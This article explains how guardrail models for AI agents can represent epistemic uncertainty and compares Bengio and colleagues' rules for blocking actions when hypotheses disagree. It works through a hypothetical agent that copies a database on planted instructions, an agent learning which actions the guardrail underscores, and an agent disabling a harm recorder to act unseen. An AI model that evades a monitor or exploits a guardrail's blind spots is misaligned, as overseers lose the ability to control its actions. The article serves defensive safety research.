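# Amortized posterior sampling and other ways to give guardrail models epistemic uncertainty

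## What a guardrail model is and what it can be unsure about

A guardrail model scores a proposed input, output or action of an AI system for harm, so that other software can allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Companies that offer large language models run guardrails alongside them, and developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code or operating a computer, use guardrails to check actions before the agent takes them. Most guardrails return one label or one number per case. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has championed a more ambitious design, in which a neural network generates explanations that fit the evidence, each about as often as it is likely to be true, to show where plausible explanations disagree about harm. The main tool for this is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds objects step by step and learns to produce each one with probability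 proportional to a given positive score.

Other methods also estimate a neural network's uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around one trained network. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to one that is too hard to compute. All of these methods bear on how far anyone should rely on a low harm score. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues that safety tests before release are only spot checks, so a guardrail should estimate the risk case by case while the system runs.

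### From input to decision

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects, such as a language model's input and output, and determines whether and how to intervene to lower their risk. For chat systems, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) separates judging whether a user's request is unsafe from judging whether the response is unsafe given the request. Existing guardrail models mostly estimate $p(y \mid x)$ directly, where $x$ is the text and $y$ is the label "safe" or "unsafe".

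Guards for agents take more input. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives the general form $r_t = G(x, \tau_t)$, where the guard $G$ maps the task $x$ and the agent's trajectory so far, $\tau_t$, to a safety judgment $r_t$. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), which is for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a candidate action. It either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns brief feedback and the agent proposes another.

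Guards usually turn a score into a decision with a simple rule. One rule in *RePolicy* (2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe when the guard's probability of "Yes" is at least 0.5. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a middle class, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers prompts in Bangla, also accounts for doubt. It refuses a prompt if the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review if the score is lower but $q = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$ reaches 0.45, and allows it otherwise. $q$ is large when no label has a high probability, but it comes from the same single distribution as the unsafe score. With two labels, an unsafe score of 0.03 always gives $q = 0.03$, whatever the reason for the score.

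### Two routes to a 3 percent risk

Suppose a company's agent proposes to copy a customer database to an outside server, and three explanations fit the guardrail's logs. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Probability, given the evidence | Probability of harm if it is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine backup | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Software test that uses real customer data | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
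| Theft, on instructions that an attacker planted | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.032 |

The average harm probability is 0.032, and the possibility of theft accounts for more than half of it. A batch of automated refunds gets the same score if long records show that 3.2 percent go wrong for reasons nobody can foresee. Looking up the owner of the outside server may reveal within a minute that the copy is almost certainly harmful, or that its risk is closer to 1 percent, but further investigation won't change the figure for the refunds.

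The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or very unsure of an estimate of 20 percent for lack of data. It also acknowledges that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. The source matters for a guardrail when it can do something other than allow or block, such as ask a person or gather evidence, or when the operator wants a rule more cautious than the average.

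A prediction about several outcomes together can show the difference, which a single probability cannot. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates this with two coins that have identical predictions for one toss but different predictions for a series of tosses. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to image classifiers, whose ordinary outputs do not distinguish a truly ambiguous picture from a shortage of training data. In the database case, suppose two such copies share one explanation and are otherwise independent. The probability that both do harm is $0.90 \times 0.01^2 + 0.08 \times 0.05^2 + 0.02 \times 0.95^2$, or about 0.018. For two independent refund batches, it is $0.032^2$, or about 0.001.

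### The vocabulary

The second column of the table is a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis, $P(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)$. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's "Scientist AI" design, uses a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so the simpler of two theories that fit equally well gets more weight.

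The *posterior predictive* is the harm probability averaged over hypotheses, with the posterior as weights:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_H P(H \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, H, D)$$

where $a$ is the proposed action. In the table it is 0.032. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the safety case for averaging: if two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them predicts harm, ordinary training leaves a network free to put all its weight on the other. An average has its own weakness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom, nobody knows which, is right. If that member is in the minority in predicting harm, the committee's vote will hide the danger, which is why they look for bounds more cautious than the average.

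*Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even when the correct hypothesis is known, as with the refunds. *Epistemic* uncertainty is what more data or computation could remove. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) say it arises because several theories, models or parameter settings can be compatible with the same limited data.

A *mode* is a separate region of high posterior probability, such as one family of similar explanations. The many variants of the theft story, with different attackers and servers, together form one mode. Jain and colleagues note that when modes are far apart and occupy a tiny share of the space, a sampler that moves by small random steps may take exponentially long to get from one to another. *Mode coverage* is how closely the share of samples a method draws from each mode matches that mode's share of the posterior probability.

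*Amortization* means training a network once so that it can quickly generate approximate posterior samples for new cases, without a new search each time. This moves computation from the moment of decision to the training run. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assign this task to a network they call the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements relevant to a query. A *latent explanation* is such a statement, or a causal structure or chain of reasoning that would account for what is observed. The word "posterior" can also be used loosely, as with LLaDA-Guard, the guard that Lek and colleagues built. It compares how probable the text is under the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and converts the ratio into a probability. The result is a posterior over the two labels and does not explain why the text would be harmful.

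*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 3 percent of actions that score 0.03 should turn out harmful. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Calibration does not separate the database copy from the refunds, because a guardrail that gives both 0.032 can be right about the frequency in each group.

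### Splitting the entropy

The usual attempt to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty starts from Shannon entropy, which for a yes-or-no event of probability $p$ is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ and predicts harm with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i$ is the average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i H(p_i)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

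The expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the true hypothesis. The mutual information $I$ is the rest, and measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average. It is zero when all hypotheses agree. Researchers commonly interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble of $M$ networks, each weight is $1/M$.

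The formula works as hoped on the database copy, where the total of 0.204 bits consists of 0.101 bits of expected entropy and 0.103 bits of mutual information. The total for the refunds is also 0.204 bits, but all of it is expected entropy. Nobody disputes the identity, which is a theorem, but people disagree about the labels.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that epistemic uncertainty should mean ignorance, whereas mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses. If a learner has no idea of a coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally probable, the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.28 is mutual information and 0.72 counts as aleatoric. A learner who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails knows much more, yet has 1 bit of mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues also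 doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to the total. The supposedly aleatoric part is an average over the learner's present beliefs, so a learner who knows little will misjudge the noise as well.

Their experiments show why this matters when comparing methods. They trained deep ensembles with ten members and Laplace approximations with ten samples on image tasks. One task was to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, and the test shapes drifted towards squares, which should raise mainly the aleatoric term. That is roughly what happened with the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation most of the added uncertainty appeared in the epistemic term. An auditor who set the same "epistemic uncertainty" threshold for both methods would therefore be applying it to two different quantities.

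In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) treat the two terms as the current model's estimates of how much uncertainty would remain and how much would disappear after infinitely more data. These estimates can be far off even in very simple models with exact inference, because a model that has seen little data simulates future data badly. They prefer to start from the decision, defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action and its reducible part as the amount by which new data would lower that loss. Suppose blocking carries a loss of 1 and harm a loss of 50. Allowing the database copy has an expected loss of $50 \times 0.032 = 1.6$, so blocking is better, at a loss of 1. If an investigation first revealed the true explanation, the guardrail could allow the copy if it was a backup and block it otherwise, for an expected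 loss of $0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.55$. The investigation therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.45, which an operator can compare directly with the loss from investigating, unlike a reduction in uncertainty measured in bits.

The strongest objection is that the popular measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts the popular definition, which is uncertainty that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All training data come from one situation, where the labels are coin flips. In a second situation, which never occurs in training, the label equals a hidden bit. The mutual information about the second situation stays at one full bit no matter how much training data is added, so the uncertainty is epistemic by the measure but not by the definition. A single observation from the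 second situation removes it, so the definition works only if "more data" includes data from other situations. This matters for a guardrail because ten million logs of ordinary backups may contain nothing about how an agent behaves under planted instructions, while a few deliberate tests might settle the question.

### Explanations and predictors

The formula above leaves open what the hypotheses are. They can be latent explanations of the case at hand, such as backup or theft, or they can be predictors, meaning different settings of a network's weights that fit the training data about equally well. Writing $z$ for an explanation of case $x$ and $\theta$ for the weights, a full treatment would average over both:

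$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, D) = \int p(\theta \mid D) \sum_z p(z \mid x, \theta)\; p(\text{harm} \mid x, z, \theta)\; d\theta$$

Researchers mostly use GFlowNets for the sum over $z$, or for explicit theories that cover many cases at once, such as causal graphs. They use ensembles and Laplace approximations for the integral over $\theta$, and variational inference for either. The vocabulary does not distinguish uncertainty about $z$ from uncertainty about $\theta$. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) keeps the model fixed, varies the reading of an ambiguous input, and labels the resulting disagreement aleatoric. By that convention, the uncertainty between backup and theft might also count as aleatoric, although checking who owns the server could resolve it.

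Disagreement between predictors does not measure disagreement between explanations. Suppose that several networks train on a vast number of cases just like the database copy, 2 percent of which were theft. The output that minimizes each network's loss is 0.032. If training succeeds, every network outputs that figure and the ensemble shows no disagreement, even though the three explanations differ as much as before. Young proves that this happens whenever training drives all members to the same best predictor. In an experiment with eight small networks, on a problem where the true mutual information was 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Calibration checks do not detect this failure, because the networks' average prediction matches the actual frequency.

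The theorem does not cover an ensemble trained on one limited dataset that many different networks can fit perfectly. The members of such an ensemble do disagree, but in the linear case that Young works out, the size of their disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights and matches the true uncertainty only if that scale is right. Practical ensembles fall somewhere between the limited-data case and the one the theorem covers, so how well their disagreement matches the true uncertainty has to be measured.

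Sampling explanations also can't replace measuring doubt about the predictor. A single network that samples explanations has one set of weights, which may be wrong. If planted instructions were rare in its training data, it might give theft a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02. The average would drop to about 0.014, and the samples would not show that another network, equally good on the training data, gives a far higher figure. Training several samplers separately could expose this. Doubt about the explanation can be reduced by looking more closely at the case, but reducing doubt about the predictor takes more training data or a different kind of data.

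### When the theft explanation is missing

If harm is fifty times as bad as a block, the break-even point is a harm probability of 0.02, and the operator blocks any action above it. With all three explanations, the database copy scores 0.032 and the guardrail blocks it. If the method never produces the theft explanation, the other two share the whole probability, the average drops to $0.013/0.98$, or about 0.013, and the guardrail allows the copy.

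Leaving out theft lowers the epistemic uncertainty as well as the score. The mutual information falls from 0.103 bits to 0.004 because backup and test imply nearly the same probability of harm. A rule that referred cases with high epistemic uncertainty to a person would therefore also let this case through.

Samples can miss an explanation by chance. If theft has a probability of 2 percent, ten samples from the exact posterior will contain no theft with probability $0.98^{10}$, about 82 percent, and a hundred samples with probability 13 percent. Wimmer and colleagues make a similar point about ensembles, which seldom have more than five to ten members because of the compute required, and so tend to undersample regions of low probability. Drawing more samples reduces this risk but does little if the network has failed to learn the mode. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety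 Bounds*, Bengio considers missing modes the really serious danger, worse than implausible extra hypotheses, which mainly make a guardrail too cautious. Sampling from the network is unlikely to reveal a missing mode, because the network gives it almost no probability. If the network gives theft a one in a million chance, a hundred thousand samples will contain no theft about nine times out of ten.

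## Rules for blocking an action when hypotheses disagree

Even a guardrail that has the exact posterior, with no explanation missing, needs a rule for turning it into a decision. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., UAI 2025) compares three such rules. Each rule gives a proposed action a harm score, and the guardrail blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold $C$. The rules differ in how much an unlikely hypothesis that predicts harm can raise the score.

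### Three ways to score the database copy

The *average rule* scores an action by its posterior predictive harm probability, which is the posterior-weighted average across hypotheses. The *product rule* uses the harm probability from the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. The *plausible-set rule* uses the highest harm probability among a set of plausible hypotheses.

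To build the plausible set, the guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. The hypothesis in place $n$ belongs to the set if

$$P(H_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(H_m \mid D)$$

To be included, a hypothesis must hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The operator chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha$ includes more hypotheses and makes the guardrail more cautious.

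For the database copy, the quantities are as follows.

| Explanation | Posterior | Harm probability if true | Product | Share used for the plausible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine backup | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 |
| Software test | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082 |
| Theft | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 |

The average rule gives 0.032. Theft has the largest product, so the product rule gives 0.95. The plausible-set rule also gives 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.01$, because all three explanations qualify. At $\alpha = 0.05$, theft no longer qualifies and the score is 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.1$, only the backup qualifies and the score is 0.01. The batch of refunds, whose risk has a single well-supported explanation, scores 0.032 under every rule. The product rule and a sufficiently cautious plausible-set rule can therefore separate the two cases, but the average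 rule cannot.

The product rule can be less cautious than the average rule. If the probability of theft were 0.0095 and that of a backup 0.9105, the backup would have the largest product by a small margin, and the product rule's score would fall from 0.95 to 0.01. The average would still be 0.022. An operator whose break-even point is 0.02 would therefore block the copy under the average rule but allow it under the product rule.

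Both of the newer rules also depend on how finely the hypotheses divide the possibilities. If a more detailed description splits theft into 100 equally probable variants and leaves the other two explanations whole, each variant has a posterior of 0.0002. The product rule then selects the backup and gives 0.01, while the plausible set at $\alpha = 0.01$ excludes every variant and gives 0.05. The average stays at 0.032 because it sums over the variants. This is awkward for a guardrail whose hypotheses are written in ordinary language, because the same explanation can be worded in many ways.

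An older rule of this family fixes the share of the posterior that the set must cover. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that adds models of the world in order of probability until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, and then plans for the worst of them. In the database case, backup and test already cover 0.98 of the posterior, so the set excludes theft at $\beta = 0.95$ but includes it at $\beta = 0.99$. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues instead withhold a prediction when issuing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, relative to abstaining.

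### The bound for independent data

The argument for the product rule is that, given enough data, its score is at least as high as the harm probability under the true hypothesis. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the hypotheses are distinct and can be put in a numbered list (a *countable* class), and that the true hypothesis, $H^*$, is among them and has a prior above zero.

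For any false hypothesis $H$, each new observation $z$ multiplies the ratio $P(H \mid D)/P(H^* \mid D)$ by $P(z \mid H)/P(z \mid H^*)$. When the data come from $H^*$, the logarithm of this factor is negative on average. The size of that average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $H^*$ to $H$, which measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. The logarithms add up, so the ratio shrinks towards zero.

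A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 deals with all the rivals together, rather than one at a time. As *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) explains, if the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior, the posterior concentrates on it with probability 1. Any exceptions have a total prior probability of zero, so in a countable class no hypothesis with a positive prior can be an exception.

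It follows that after some number of observations $N$, the truth has a higher posterior than any rival. Write $h(H)$ for the harm probability under $H$, and $\tilde H$ for the hypothesis that the product rule selects. Then

$$P(H^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde H) \;\ge\; P(\tilde H \mid D)\,h(\tilde H) \;\ge\; P(H^* \mid D)\,h(H^*)$$

The left inequality holds because the truth now has the highest posterior, and the right one because $\tilde H$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(H^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tilde H) \ge h(H^*)$, which is Proposition 3.3 of the paper.

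The theorem is hard to apply because $N$ depends on the data and the guardrail cannot tell whether it has passed $N$. If the database copy is theft, the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.02 and $N$ is still far off. The product rule gives the right answer in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. As the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis, the average rule becomes accurate too, so the bound guarantees protection mainly when little protection is still needed. The theorem also assumes independent data, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic. The assumption fits a guardrail poorly because an agent's actions affect what it observes next and attackers change their methods.

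### The bound for all other data

If observations aren't independent, each may depend on everything before it, so a hypothesis has to assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The posterior may never settle on the true hypothesis, because another hypothesis may assign the same probabilities to everything observed so far but different probabilities to future observations. But the true hypothesis's posterior probability is still unlikely ever to fall far below its prior probability.

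The proof follows the quantity $W_t = 1/P(H^* \mid D_t)$, where $D_t$ is the first $t$ observations. $W_t$ rises when the evidence happens to count against the truth. By Bayes' rule, an observation $z$ changes it to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cdot \frac{\sum_j P(H_j \mid D_t)\,P(z \mid H_j, D_t)}{P(z \mid H^*, D_t)}$$

To find the average of $W_{t+1}$, weight each possible $z$ by its true probability, $P(z \mid H^*, D_t)$. This cancels the denominator:

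$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = W_t \sum_{z} \sum_j P(H_j \mid D_t)\,P(z \mid H_j, D_t) \;\le\; W_t$$

The sum over $z$ covers the observations that are possible under the truth, and their total probability under the mixture of hypotheses is at most 1. So $W_t$ never rises on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. For example, if a coin is fair and the true hypothesis has the same prior weight as a rival that predicts 80 percent heads, $W$ starts at 2. The first flip moves it to 2.6 on heads or 1.4 on tails, which average to 2.

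The next step is Ville's inequality, which *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes as a generalization of Markov's inequality to nonnegative supermartingales. The chance that such a process ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues compare $W_t$ to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, a buyer could plan to sell at that point and expect a profit.

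Here the starting value is $1/P(H^*)$. Let $\delta$ be the failure probability the operator will tolerate, and set $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(H^*))$. The chance that $W_t$ ever reaches $\lambda$ is then at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never drops below $\delta P(H^*)$.

Now choose $\alpha < \delta P(H^*)$. As long as the truth's posterior stays at or above $\delta P(H^*)$, it exceeds $\alpha$. The combined posterior in the definition of the plausible set is never more than 1, so the truth qualifies for the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the truth's own:

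$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, H^*, D_t) \;\le\; \max_{H \in S_\alpha(D_t)} P(\text{harm} \mid a, H, D_t)$$

where $S_\alpha(D_t)$ is the plausible set and $a$ the proposed action. This is Proposition 4.5. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it holds at every moment and for every action, with no waiting for an unknown $N$.

The same argument gives only a weak bound for the product rule. The true harm probability is at most the largest product divided by $\delta P(H^*)$. In the database case, with a prior of 0.1 on the true hypothesis and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.019/0.005 = 3.8$, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

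A better proof could not raise the lower bound on the true hypothesis's posterior by much. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation is certain under a false hypothesis but has probability $\delta$ under the true one, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions from then on. If that observation occurs and the true hypothesis has a small prior, its posterior falls to roughly $\delta$ times the prior and stays there. A thief would have this effect if their first log entry looked just like a backup's and they made no slip afterwards.

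### How small alpha has to be

The condition $\alpha < \delta P(H^*)$ depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, which the operator doesn't know. If that prior is one in a million and the operator wants 99 percent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-8}$. The plausible set could then contain more than ten million hypotheses, even if the leading one held 90 percent of the posterior. A single alarming hypothesis in the set is enough to block an action.

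One in a million is also a generous prior. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, a hypothesis with that prior is about 20 bits long, less than three characters of ordinary computer text. A 1,000-bit hypothesis would have a prior near $10^{-301}$.

The database example shows that a workable $\alpha$ can come with a weak guarantee. Suppose the theft hypothesis is true and its prior and posterior are both 0.02. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the rule catches the theft, but the theorem's lower bound on the probability that theft stays in the set throughout is only $1 - 0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

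The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The program gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and the leftover probability is its chance of asking the demonstrator for help. In a toy test, the demonstrator chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. The test used about half a million possible models and set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left the agency.

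If the half million models start with equal weight, the chance that the true one ever leaves the set is at most about five in a billion. So a tiny $\alpha$ can be practical when an expert is available to answer questions and the answers quickly eliminate wrong models. This success doesn't follow from the theory, though. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and that limit grows as $\alpha^{-3}$. In the toy test the limit is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but the sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The researchers say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating the true model's prior weight, but they suggest pretraining on a stretch of demonstrations and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which should usually give the true model much more weight. This helps little if each wrong model disagrees with the true one at just one step,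 because the data then eliminate wrong models one at a time.

A related construction avoids the unknown prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, apply the same kind of argument to the ratio between a hypothesis's prior and its posterior. They keep every hypothesis whose posterior exceeds $\delta$ times its prior, and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis never leaves the set. A guardrail could block on the worst member of this set. The theft hypothesis would then stay in the set until its posterior fell to $\delta$ times its prior.

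This would make the guardrail even more cautious. Every hypothesis starts in the set, and a bizarre one with a prior of $10^{-30}$ stays there until data count against it. The plausible set of Bengio and colleagues can drop such a hypothesis because membership takes the prior into account, which is also why the set's guarantee depends on the prior.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a *bandit*, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. The problem was small enough for exact calculation, with 10 arms that each had a known list of 10 random binary features. A hidden binary vector determined which features were rewarded, so there were $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ hypotheses. An arm's average reward was the number of rewarded features it had, and each actual reward varied around that average with a variance of 1.

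If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which counted as a death. The limit was near the average reward that the best arm can be expected to offer. The agent favored arms with high expected reward, so its goal conflicted with safety, much as the pursuit of profit might. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes: the average rule, the product rule, the plausible-set rule, and a "cheating" guardrail that had access to the hidden vector and so used the true harm probability.

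| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero for a low enough threshold, high at $C = 0.1$ | Generally higher than with the average rule |
| Average rule | Zero for low thresholds, frequent for higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Product rule | Low | Low, as with the plausible set at small $\alpha$ |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Low | Low, because it rejected almost every action |
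| Plausible set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average rule | Similar to the average rule |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, until early deaths cut it at $C = 0.1$ |

At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the plausible-set rule sometimes led to more deaths and less reward than the average rule, and sometimes to fewer deaths and more reward. The plausible-set rule is more complex, but it had no clear advantage in this experiment.

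The design of the test partly explains this. Each episode drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and the agent computed its posterior exactly, so the average rule was calibrated by construction. The cautious rules are meant to protect against a prior that gives the truth too little weight. An experiment that drew the hidden vector from a distribution different from the agent's prior would test them more fairly.

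The deaths under the cheating guardrail have a different cause. A threshold on single actions does not limit the risk of a whole run. If each of the 25 actions in a run carries a 10 percent risk of an explosion, the risk for the run is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 percent. To keep the run's risk below 5 percent, each action's risk would have to stay below about 0.2 percent.

Another experiment measured how often the plausible-set score was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms at random and never had an action rejected. The hidden vector's prior is $1/1{,}024$, so the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. At larger $\alpha$, the observed frequency was well above this bound, but only because of the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true harm probability was 0.5, a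 large $\alpha$ usually gave a score that was too low. An auditor who measures how often a guardrail errs on the safe side should therefore do so separately for the dangerous cases.

### Where the posterior would come from

All three rules assume a Bayesian oracle, which returns the exact posterior and the harm probability under each hypothesis. One of the paper's authors has agreed with the obvious objection that building the oracle is the hard part and choosing a cautious rule afterwards is comparatively easy. A list of 1,024 vectors doesn't help identify the hypotheses that might explain why an agent is copying a database.

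Bengio and colleagues propose that amortized inference may supply the posterior. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite networks that sample causal structures and others that sample from intractable posteriors in language models. In his blog post on the paper, Bengio adds that such estimators approach the true posterior as computation grows, without requiring unlimited data. If so, more computing power would make this kind of guardrail safer. But his claim is about the limit, and the bounds do not yet account for the errors of a network that has not converged.

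Amortized sampling also suits the average rule better than the plausible-set rule, even though the plausible-set rule has the better guarantee. A network that samples hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability estimates the average directly. Bengio and colleagues remark that approximating the plausible set, whether by amortization or by random sampling, is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. To decide whether a hypothesis belongs to the plausible set, the guardrail needs its posterior probability and the combined probability of all hypotheses ranked above it. At $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, some members of the set may appear only once in a hundred million samples.

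For the product rule, the guardrail has to search for a maximum when it makes a decision. One proposed method is to sample at a low temperature, which exaggerates differences in probability so that samples cluster around the highest values. This could find a cautious hypothesis without listing every hypothesis, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most cautious one that is still plausible.

Errors also distort a maximum more than an average. If the network wrongly gives one plausible hypothesis a harm probability of 0.9, the plausible-set score is at least 0.9, whereas the average moves only in proportion to that hypothesis's weight. Underestimates of harm are more dangerous than overestimates, because the agent that proposes actions may learn which ones the guardrail scores too low. The paper lists such loopholes among its open problems.

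Two further problems concern what the network would have to represent. The first is that a complete theory of all the evidence is too large to handle for each decision, so the authors would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. The second is defining harm. They propose treating a safety rule written in ordinary language as having several possible formal meanings, each with a probability.

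### When caution blocks harmless actions

Some simple hypotheses fit any amount of data and still predict disaster from a harmless action that nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it is possible to limit how much these hypotheses hamper the agent.

In the database case, the loss from blocking can far exceed the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the probability of theft falls to one in a million and $\alpha$ is $10^{-8}$. The plausible-set score is still 0.95, so the guardrail blocks the copy. If harm is fifty times as bad as a block, the possibility of theft adds less than 0.00005 to the expected loss from allowing the copy, while blocking it incurs a loss of 1. An operator would accept that trade only if they deeply distrusted the one-in-a-million estimate.

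One proposed remedy, following Cohen and Hutter, is to add a mentor. Their pessimistic agent can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. It does so when the mentor seems likely to achieve clearly more than the agent's own plan would in the worst case. The mentor's actions produce evidence that a purely cautious agent would never collect, and this evidence counts against hypotheses that wrongly predict disaster.

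Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, with suitable settings, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a specified class. The proofs assume that the model class contains the truth, and the method is intractable as it stands. The mentor also still has to take the early risks, so for an action as dangerous as a real data theft, the evidence would have to come from a simulation or an inspection.

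The plausible-set rule's extra caution can prevent harm that the average rule would allow. Suppose that under one hypothesis the harm label is 1 when harm *has occurred*, and under another it is 1 when someone *records* harm. While the recorder works, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. Suppose the "recorded" hypothesis has 99 percent of the posterior, and the agent proposes to disable the recorder and do damage unseen. The average rule puts the probability of harm at about 0.01 and allows the action at a threshold of 0.02. The plausible-set rule with $\alpha$ at or below 0.01 keeps both hypotheses and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues show that, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability that both hypotheses stay in the set while the recorder works approaches 1. If tampering counts as harm under the true hypothesis,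 the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### When every hypothesis is false

Both bounds require that the class of hypotheses contain the truth. Bengio and colleagues give an example where it doesn't and the posterior never converges. A coin is fair, but the prior gives weight only to two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability $p > 1/2$ and that it lands heads with probability $1-p$. Each toss multiplies the ratio of their posteriors by $p/(1-p)$ or its inverse, with equal chance, so the logarithm of the ratio is a random walk. The posterior probability of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to 1 and to 0 infinitely often.

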